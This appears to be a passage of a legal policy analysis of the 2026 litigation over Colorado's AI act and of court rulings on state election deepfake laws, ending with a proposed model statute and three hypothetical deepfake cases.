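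A bank that used AI to screen loan applications would have had to run a risk-management program, regularly assess the system's impact, and tell applicants about the AI. Rejected applicants could have asked for a person to review the decision where practical. The bank and the system's developer would each have had to publish a statement on how they managed the risk of discrimination.

Colorado's leaders had doubts about the state's AI act from the start. As xAI (2026) pointed out in its complaint, Governor Polis wrote in June 2024 of minimizing the act's "unintended consequences". In May 2025 he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and several members of Congress asked the legislature to postpone the act until January 2027, but lawmakers postponed it only until June 30, 2026.

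#### Two different constitutional claims

xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026, claiming that the act violated the First Amendment, equal protection, due process and the Constitution's limits on state control of interstate commerce. According to the National Law Review, its main objection was that the act would make developers redesign their models' output to match the state's preferred viewpoints.

That argument is stronger for some parts of the act than for others. A duty not to reject loan applicants because of their race regulates a lending decision, even if software makes it. A chatbot's answer to a question about history is much closer to speech, but the act would seldom have covered it. The public statements about discrimination risk might have been the easiest part to challenge, because the act required a company to assess itself on a politically disputed subject.

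According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later with an equal-protection claim against the exemption for AI used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The department said the exemption authorized companies to treat people differently by race or sex without the justification the Constitution requires.

The Equal Protection Clause binds governments, not private companies, which is a difficulty for the department. The exemption did not require anyone to favor one group. It meant only that doing so for these purposes was not algorithmic discrimination under this act, and other civil rights laws would still have applied. The department could reply that the state itself made the distinction, by penalizing one company for treating people differently and excusing another that did so for a purpose the state approved of.

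Officials described the act in much stronger terms. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon attacking laws that "require AI companies to infect their products with woke DEI ideology". The act's exemption permitted diversity programs but did not require them. A better objection is that companies would have adjusted accurate results to avoid unequal outcomes, since the act covered differences in impact as well as deliberate discrimination.

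#### The pause and the repeal

Within days, all three parties asked the court to put the case on hold. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27 (US District Court for the District of Colorado, *Minute Order*, 2026). Under the arrangement, Colorado would not investigate or penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). xAI had 28 days to file that request or amend its complaint after the state adopted new rules or a new law (HR Dive, 2026).

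Law firms describe the scope of the pause differently. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* says Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI. Baker McKenzie describes a broader order barring any new investigations under it. The difference would have mattered to every other company that used AI to make decisions in Colorado, but the legislature acted before the original deadline.

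LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) explains that SB 26-189 repealed and replaced Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, on May 14, 2026, and set a compliance date of January 1, 2027. Companies therefore never had to comply with the original act.

No judge decided any of the constitutional claims. The Washington Legal Foundation called the case a win for the Justice Department, which is fair only as a comment on politics. The lawsuit may have helped persuade lawmakers to replace the act, but Polis and Weiser had been asking for changes long before it began.

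The suit was ongoing in early October, when Mills reported that the attorney general would hold a hearing on rules for the new act on October 26. Mills also described enforcement as suspended, but the suspension may not cover the new act, because the April order concerned violations of the old one. xAI is not known to have filed an amended complaint or asked for an injunction against the new act, SB 26-189. Its original claims will be of little use unless the new act contains the same duties and exemption.

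### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The Justice Department's intervention in Colorado followed from an executive order President Trump signed on December 11, 2025. The order argues that a "patchwork" of state rules makes compliance too hard, especially for start-ups. It singles out Colorado's act, which it says "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

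The executive order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, and Pam Bondi did so on January 9, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*. Bondi's memo, published by the Justice Department, makes challenging state AI laws the task force's "sole responsibility". The task force may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported opposition to the order from both parties.

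An executive order does not preempt state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge to block a state law, like any other challenger. Its argument about interstate commerce has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork from other states and held that a law is not invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere. In Colorado, the Justice Department relied on equal protection instead and left the commerce claim to xAI.

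The Commerce Department was due to publish a review of "onerous" state AI laws by March 11. In late April, Axios described the review as overdue. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a new federal proposal aimed at state AI laws in July still used Colorado's act as an example, two months after the act was repealed.

The department's only other known court filing against a state AI law is its August statement in xAI's suit over Minnesota's nudification ban, which Constantin reported as support for the company. The department has therefore taken part in two cases that xAI began and is not known to have started one itself. In November it created a separate task force. Dille (2026) explains in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that this one coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI; its purpose is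 not to challenge state laws.

Congress could limit state AI laws far more than the task force could. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also stop states, for three years, from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording might well cover AB 2013, which concerns how developers build their models. The wording would be much harder to apply to laws against sharing a fake nude or a deceptive campaign video, since those laws regulate what people do with a finished tool.

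A separate House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission set national disclosure rules for training data. Neither bill is known to have become law. Unless a federal disclosure rule displaced state laws, it would not end the dispute over whether states may regulate training data disclosure. It would not settle the dispute over compelled speech in either case, because xAI could bring the same First Amendment claim against the federal rule.

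## Which drafting choices failed, and how could a law be written to last?

The three election deepfake laws that lost on free-speech grounds all restricted fakes of candidates without requiring proof that a fake had harmed anyone. Montana's law lost even though it required only a small label, exempted satire and let few people sue. A law limited to false voting instructions and the impersonation of election officials is more likely to survive a challenge, but it would leave most deepfakes of candidates to defamation law.

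### Seven laws compared

The tables cover seven election laws from six states. The newest is Vermont's Act 75, which the governor signed on March 5, 2026, and which nobody is known to have challenged. The letters show what courts have done with each drafting choice:

- C: a judge condemned it under the First or Fourteenth Amendment.
- M: a judge discussed it but did not hold it unconstitutional.
- P: a judge held that Section 230 preempts it, which is not a ruling on free speech.
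- U: no known ruling.

| Law | Harm | State of mind | Negative depictions only? | Exempt speakers | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Harm "reasonably likely" (C) | Knowledge and malice (M) | Yes (C) | Easier rules for broadcasters, websites and candidates (C) | Exempt only with a label (C) |
| California AB 2655 | Harm likely (U) | Platform knows or recklessly disregards (U) | Yes (U) | Smaller platforms (U) | Exempt without a label (U) |
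| Hawaii Act 191 | Risk of harm or of changed votes (C) | Recklessness about that risk (C) | No (M) | Broadcasters, most online services (C) | No exemption (C) |
| Montana SB 25 | Intent to injure or deceive (U) | Knew or should have known (U) | Stricter on attacks (C) | Some (U) | Exempt without a label (U) |
| Minnesota 609.771 | Intent to injure or influence (U) | Knowledge or recklessness (U) | No (U) | Stations that must carry a candidate's ad (U) | No exemption, but does not cover labeled parody (M) |
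| Texas 255.004(d) | Intent to injure or influence (U) | Intent to deceive (U) | No (U) | None (U) | No exemption (U) |
| Vermont Act 75 | Injured reputation, or an attempt to "unduly influence" an election with false information (U) | Knowledge (U) | Partly (U) | News media, online services (U) | Exempt without a label (U) |

| Law | Label | Who may sue or prosecute | Penalty | Duties on platforms |
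|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | As large as the largest text (C) | Government, any recipient (C) | Damages, legal fees, court orders (M) | None |
| California AB 2655 | Platform adds a notice (P) | Affected candidate, government lawyers (U) | Court orders, no damages (U) | Remove, label, take reports (P) |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Requirement (C); as large as the largest text (M) | Officials, person shown, candidates, voter groups (M) | Criminal penalties, fines, damages (M) | None, unless the service knows of the deception and intends it (U) |
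| Montana SB 25 | 4 percent of a video's height (U) | Officials, candidates or their party (U) | Civil penalty, then up to two years in prison (U) | None |
| Minnesota 609.771 | No label rule (U) | Prosecutors, person shown, candidates likely to be harmed (U) | Up to five years in prison, loss of office (U) | None |
| Texas 255.004(d) | A label is no defense (U) | Prosecutors (U) | Up to a year in jail (U) | None |
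| Vermont Act 75 | Easily readable, no fixed size (U) | Prosecutors, candidate shown (U) | Fine of up to $1,000, or $15,000 in the worst cases (U) | None for users' posts |

Montana's row has many U's because Judge Watters found viewpoint discrimination and poor tailoring but is not known to have ruled on each feature separately.

A state could fix some of the faults in the table and still lose. Hawaii's law treated praise and criticism alike, so singling out attacks cannot explain every defeat. Montana's law left out three features that had hurt California's: the huge label, the label on satire and lawsuits by ordinary voters. All three laws focused on election speech, and none required actual harm. In each case, the judge also found that the state could have restricted less speech.

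Judge Park described the criminal penalties in Hawaii's Act 191 without criticizing them, and discussed voter groups' right to sue only when deciding whether the plaintiffs had standing. In California, by contrast, Judge Mendez said AB 2839 went beyond defamation law most significantly by letting any recipient sue. No court has condemned the criminal penalties, so softening them alone would not answer any court's objection.

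### The repairs and what they cost

#### Harm that nobody has to prove

Mendez and Park both objected to laws that impose penalties based on what a fake might do. In his final order for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, Mendez cited an appeals court's remark that a ban on practices "likely to harm" is vague partly because it sets no threshold.

One fix is to require proof of a specific injury. The Ninth Circuit has said that exceptions to the protection of false speech usually involve tangible harm or a material benefit to the speaker. A state could therefore punish a campaign that raises money with a fake confession, much as the 2013 Stolen Valor Act punishes lies told for gain. But many people who make political deepfakes earn nothing from them, and lost votes are almost impossible to prove because ballots are secret. In most cases the only injury left would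 be to the candidate's reputation, for which defamation law already provides a remedy.

The other repair is to limit the law to a subject on which lies are plainly harmful. Mendez suggested false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. He cited the law professor Eugene Volokh, who thinks that restrictions on lies about election procedures may raise fewer problems, but that lies about campaigns and government officials should be immune from liability. Someone sent to the wrong polling place can lose their vote whatever their politics. The law should leave out claims about who is eligible to vote, which people can sincerely dispute.

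The cost is large. A convincing video of a candidate confessing to bribery, posted a week before the vote, would be outside the law.

#### Laws that punish only attacks

A legislature can remove viewpoint discrimination by covering every deceptive fake, whichever side it helps. Unlike most fixes, this one broadens the law, so the state must justify restricting more speech.

The rule against viewpoint discrimination also conflicts with requiring harm to a candidate, because a fake that injures a candidate's reputation is by definition negative. Mendez suggested allowing lawsuits only by candidates who had actually been harmed, because that would resemble defamation law. But a statute that followed his suggestion could fail under his own reasoning. He wrote that a law that discriminates by viewpoint fails even if it regulates only unprotected speech, and he cited a 2023 Fourth Circuit decision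 against a law on "derogatory reports" about candidates.

A state can avoid the conflict by relying on ordinary defamation law, which protects everyone's reputation and does not single out politicians, or by defining the harm as one done to voters.

#### Knowledge of what?

California's AB 2839 required knowledge and malice but failed in court, so a strict mental-state requirement will not save a law that covers too much. It still matters what the speaker must know or be reckless about. Defamation law already punishes recklessness about the truth, but Hawaii's law punished recklessness about a risk to a candidate's prospects, which a speaker cannot measure.

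A safer statute would require that the speaker knew the recording was fake, knew the statement was false, and intended voters to act on it. But it would not cover someone who strongly suspects a clip is fake and forwards it anyway. Prosecutors would also need evidence of what the person knew, such as private messages or the software files used to make a video.

#### Exemptions for some speakers and for satire

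State deepfake laws often exempt broadcasters and websites because they pass on other people's material. A legislature could instead exempt anyone who shows a fake to report on it or discuss it. That would treat a blogger and a television station alike, though a dishonest blogger could spread a fake by pretending to wonder whether it was real. Stations would still need some exemptions because federal law requires them to carry candidates' ads. A narrower law, such as one against deliberately sending voters to the wrong polling place, would need fewer exemptions because news organizations have no reason to do that.

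Calvert concludes from the Hawaii ruling that lawmakers should restrict no more speech than necessary and should protect satire. An exemption for satire is not enough by itself. Montana's law had one but did not define satire, and a committee waited four months for an official to agree that its mailers qualified.

A better law would make the state prove intent to deceive. Mendez noted that a parody could violate AB 2839 even if it misled nobody, because looking authentic was enough. If intent to deceive is part of the offense, a satirist does not have to qualify for an exemption. The drawback is that a deceiver can claim to have been joking, and the state must disprove it.

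#### Labels

A label should be short, readable and accurate for everything that must carry it. Limiting the requirement to paid ads by political organizations would bring it closer to ordinary campaign finance disclosure, but it would then miss anonymous posts. Experiments also suggest that labels only partly undo the effect of a fake.

Even a short notice faces strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit if it applies to political speech. Mendez complained that the label California wanted to keep would have applied to satire but not to fakes meant to deceive. A general labeling rule would avoid that imbalance, but he did not say it would be constitutional.

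#### Who enforces the law, and against whom

Letting only the attorney general enforce a law prevents political opponents from suing under it. However, attorneys general usually belong to a party and might overlook deepfakes that help it. A right to a quick court ruling would protect speakers from long investigations, though it would add to the courts' work.

A state can avoid preemption by Section 230 by imposing no duty on platforms to remove or label users' posts. But if the maker is anonymous or abroad, the fake may stay online through the election. States cannot solve that problem by better drafting, but Congress can, as it did for intimate images in the Take It Down Act.

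### Severability clauses and legislative records

A severability clause tells courts to keep the valid parts of a statute if they strike down the rest, but what remains can be less fair than the original law. AB 2839 had such a clause, and it did not help because the labeling requirement California wanted to keep would have burdened humorists but not deceivers.

A severability clause works only if each part of the law can operate without the others. A legislature should put voting instructions, impersonation and labels in separate sections, each with its own definitions and limits. It should also say which parts become invalid together. For example, if a label serves only to exempt content from a ban, the label provision should end when the ban does.

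A good record of the evidence is harder to produce. In an order published by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF), Park found no sign that Hawaii's legislature had considered milder measures or examples of deepfakes that had affected elections. California's legislature did have examples, but the state could not show that the alternatives would fail. Under a Supreme Court decision that Mendez quoted, a state must show more than "that the chosen route is easier".

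A thin legislative record does not by itself invalidate a law, since Park accepted research from Hawaii's experts as evidence of a compelling interest. But it leaves a state dependent on witnesses it finds after someone has sued. Minnesota relied on such witnesses, and the judge excluded one of them for citing an article that did not exist.

Before passing a law, a legislature could collect three kinds of evidence:

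- For each known fake in the state, it could record how many people saw it, how long a correction took and how many of the same people saw the correction.
- It could pay for a rapid correction service during one election and publish the results.
- It could list the existing laws that might apply and identify a realistic fake that none of them covers.

This would take at least one election cycle, and the results might favor the law's opponents. If corrections reached most voters in time, the state would have shown that it did not need the ban.

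### How Vermont rewrote its bill

Vermont's S.23, which became Act 75, shows a legislature making some of these repairs. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2025) reproduces the successive drafts, starting with the bill that seven senators introduced on January 22, 2025. The final law differs from it in several ways:

- The first draft covered people who "should have known" that media was deceptive. The act requires knowledge.
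- The first draft covered media that someone made with intent to injure a candidate's reputation, influence an election or deceive a voter. The act covers a realistic depiction that injures a candidate's reputation. It also covers one that attempts to "unduly influence" an election "by providing materially false information to voters".
- The label no longer has to match the largest text. It must be easily readable and, as far as possible, accessible to people with disabilities.
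- An exemption now protects online services that carry other people's content.
- The original exemption for satire remains, and the act makes clear that it protects people who share satire as well as those who make it.

These changes address several of Mendez's criticisms, and the legislature's papers on the bill include his final order. The changes were probably not a response to the Hawaii ruling of January 30, 2026. According to Citizen Portal's *Senate committee tweaks S.23 on synthetic election media* (2026), an AI-written summary of a hearing, a Senate committee was already discussing the accessibility rule and the "materially false" standard two weeks before that ruling.

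The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2026) still has weaknesses in its final text. Its reputation clause covers only attacks, the kind of distinction that Mendez and Watters treated as viewpoint discrimination. Nobody can say exactly when influence becomes undue. The act has special rules for broadcasters and publications. It contains no findings and no severability clause, though many states have a general severability rule that applies without one.

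Under one test in the first draft, a person had to appear to say or do "something that did not occur". The rewriting created a problem because the clause on reputation no longer requires anything in the media to be false, but the new label must state that the media "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". If a group used AI to animate a candidate speaking words he really said, as Senate Republicans did with Chuck Schumer in 2025, and the video hurt his reputation, the group might have to tell viewers that he never said them. Vermont could answer that the filmed performance did not occur, but the notice would still mislead many viewers, and a court would have reason to doubt that it is purely factual.

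Hawaii's July 2026 replacement law relies on consent instead and covers every kind of ad. But politicians rarely consent to attacks on themselves, so judges may still have to decide how the law applies to political satire.

### A redraft and three fakes

The following model combines the main repairs:

1. During the 30 days before an election and until voting ends, no one may communicate a false statement about the date, time, place or method of voting if they know it is false and intend it to keep someone from casting a valid vote.
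2. During the same period, no one may imitate an election official or election office to make voters act on an instruction or announcement that they know the office did not issue. The state must prove material harm, meaning that a voter lost the chance to cast a valid vote or that the office reasonably had to spend money on a correction.
3. A political committee that pays to distribute an ad must add a readable or audible notice if the ad realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, and someone made or altered the depiction digitally. The notice is "Digitally altered image", or the same words with "video" or "voice". It applies whether the ad praises or criticizes the person.
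4. Only the attorney general may enforce this act. The maximum civil penalty is $10,000 under sections 1 and 2 and $500 under section 3. Anyone under investigation may ask a court to decide within seven days whether the act applies.
5. This act does not make an online service liable for content that someone else provides.
6. Sections 1, 2 and 3 are independent. If a court holds part of one invalid, that whole section ends and the others continue.

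Sections 1 and 2 do not mention AI. In a large experiment, fake videos were about as believable as the same stories in text, so a state would have trouble explaining why it punished a false polling address in a cloned voice but not in a leaflet. The 30-day limit also has a drawback, because a lie about absentee ballots may cause harm before the 30 days begin.

#### The satirical video

Three weeks before a general election, a comedian posts an AI video of a governor who is running for re-election. In the video, the governor announces a tax on beach umbrellas and asks for "four more years." The comedian adds no label, and she hopes the video will lose him votes.

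Hawaii's Act 191 arguably covers the video. The video identifies a candidate and, taken literally, supports his reelection, so it counts as an advertisement even though nobody paid for it. The governor never made the speech, and the comedian consciously accepts the risk of changing votes. The remaining issue is whether a reasonable viewer would believe the video. If so, the comedian has committed a petty misdemeanor, and the governor or a voter group could sue her. A label would protect her, but it would have to be as large as the subtitles, which fill the screen with the governor's words.

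Montana's SB 25 probably does not cover the comedian's joke. The law applies to people "working in an official election capacity" who pay for or sponsor a message, and she just posted a joke. It also exempts satire. But it does not define "satire" or "working in an official election capacity", so she could still face a complaint.

Under the redraft, she can post the video because it contains no voting instructions, does not imitate an election office and is not a committee's paid ad. She does not have to prove that it is satire.

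#### The altered attack mailer

In the same week, a political committee mails out a photograph of a legislator after digitally adding a pride flag to it. In the accompanying text, the committee criticizes his votes and tells readers to reject him. The example resembles the mailers in the Montana case.

Hawaii's law covers this mailer if a reasonable reader would think he had carried the flag, and a reader plausibly would. The committee could avoid liability with a disclaimer as large as the headline and a citation to the original photograph. Without them, it risks prosecution and a suit for damages.

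Under Montana's law, the committee is a sponsor, the mailer shows a candidate, and the committee may well intend to injure his reputation. A much smaller label would be enough. Satire needs no label, but the committee cannot be sure that an official will agree the mailer is satire.

The redraft requires the label "Digitally altered image" whether the flag was meant as an insult or a compliment. This wording describes only the picture, whereas Montana's longer label might also cast doubt on the claims about his votes. The gas pump mailer from the Montana case would need no notice, because nobody would take the scene for a real event.

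#### The fake call from an election official

The evening before the election, thousands of voters get a call in a clone of the county clerk's voice, falsely saying that their polling place has moved.

Neither Hawaii's Act 191 nor Montana's SB 25 would normally cover this call. Hawaii's act applies only to advertisements that take a side on a candidate or ballot question, and the caller mentions neither. Montana's law covers media that depicts a candidate or party. It could apply only if the clerk were on the ballot and the caller were one of the sponsors it covers. Both laws restrict the mailer more than the call, even though the call is the fake most likely to keep someone from voting.

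Section 1 of the redraft covers the call directly, and the state does not have to find a voter who went to the wrong place. Section 2 also applies if the call caused material harm, such as the cost of sending text messages to correct it. In Hawaii, section 1 would add little, because the state already punishes knowingly false statements about where and how to vote.

Vermont's act also covers the call, but it only requires the caller to say at the start and end that the call depicts speech that did not occur. That disclosure would defeat the purpose of the fake, but the fine for omitting it is at most $1,000 for a first violation without intent to cause violence. That is small for an attempt to mislead thousands of voters, and even the redraft's higher maximum may not deter a well-funded campaign.

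Section 1 has the best chance of being upheld, because of the Supreme Court's remark in *Mansky* about messages that mislead voters about voting procedure. Section 2 has some support from the Court's comments in *Alvarez* about impersonating officers. Section 3 is the most likely to be struck down, at least in the Ninth Circuit, so section 6 keeps the other sections in force if that happens.

### Which lessons apply to other AI rules?

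Some of these lessons apply beyond elections. Any state that restricts speech by content should expect to need evidence of harm and proof that milder measures fail. States had both when their highest courts upheld laws against sharing real intimate images. Minnesota has good evidence of harm to support its ban on nudification tools, but it has yet to show that requiring reasonable safeguards would not work. The law also makes companies liable without requiring knowledge, which raises the state-of-mind problem outside elections.

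The advice to require plain facts also applies to disclosure laws. The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report their own emissions, but it blocked a rule that made social media companies report on politically disputed categories of speech. Severability also matters there, since the valid emissions rules could still be struck down along with the invalid one. Section 230 can defeat any state law that treats an online service as the publisher of its users' posts, whatever their subject.

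Other lessons depend on the subject being politics:

- Rebuttals and labels can help voters whom a fake might mislead, but neither repairs the harm of a fake nude.
- An intent to influence voters separates almost nothing from ordinary campaigning. An intent to make customers pay for something that does not exist is much easier to distinguish from honest selling.
- A business that sells a product gets a more lenient test for factual notices than a satirist does, so the failure of California's and Hawaii's labels is a poor guide to whether a chatbot must identify itself.
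- Election laws let politicians regulate criticism of themselves, which gives judges an extra reason for suspicion. A legislature that regulates image generators or training data usually has less of a personal interest.

### A small and uneven sample

Only three rulings directly address whether a state election deepfake law violates the First Amendment, and the Montana ruling is preliminary. All three come from trial courts in the Ninth Circuit and involve some of the same precedents and lawyers, so they are weaker evidence than three rulings from different regions would be.

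Challengers also choose which laws to attack and where, and they have reason to start with broad laws in places with helpful precedents. The Montana complaint, as quoted in Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*, called SB 25 "the latest in a long line of Montana laws" that federal courts had struck down after officials used them against critics of legislators' voting records. This does not always work. The group that represented Christopher Kohls in California also sued in Minnesota, where the courts ruled on standing and delay.

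The plaintiffs are also a skewed sample. Most were satirists or people who wanted to share satire, and Montana's regulator decided that the mailers in his state were satire too. No judge has had to decide whether a state may punish someone who made a convincing fake confession and hoped that voters would believe it. A court might object less to the same statute in a case against that kind of defendant.

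It is also hard to tell which faults decided the cases. Mendez listed at least six problems with AB 2839 but did not say whether any one of them alone would have decided the case. The comparison with Montana helps a little, but Watters' known reasons are brief.

Most of the laws still in force have never faced a known challenge, so they provide even less guidance. No judge has approved Minnesota's or Texas's wording, so it would be a mistake to copy it because it has survived. The redraft is also untested, and the closest recent ruling, on Minnesota's ban on election misinformation, went against the state.
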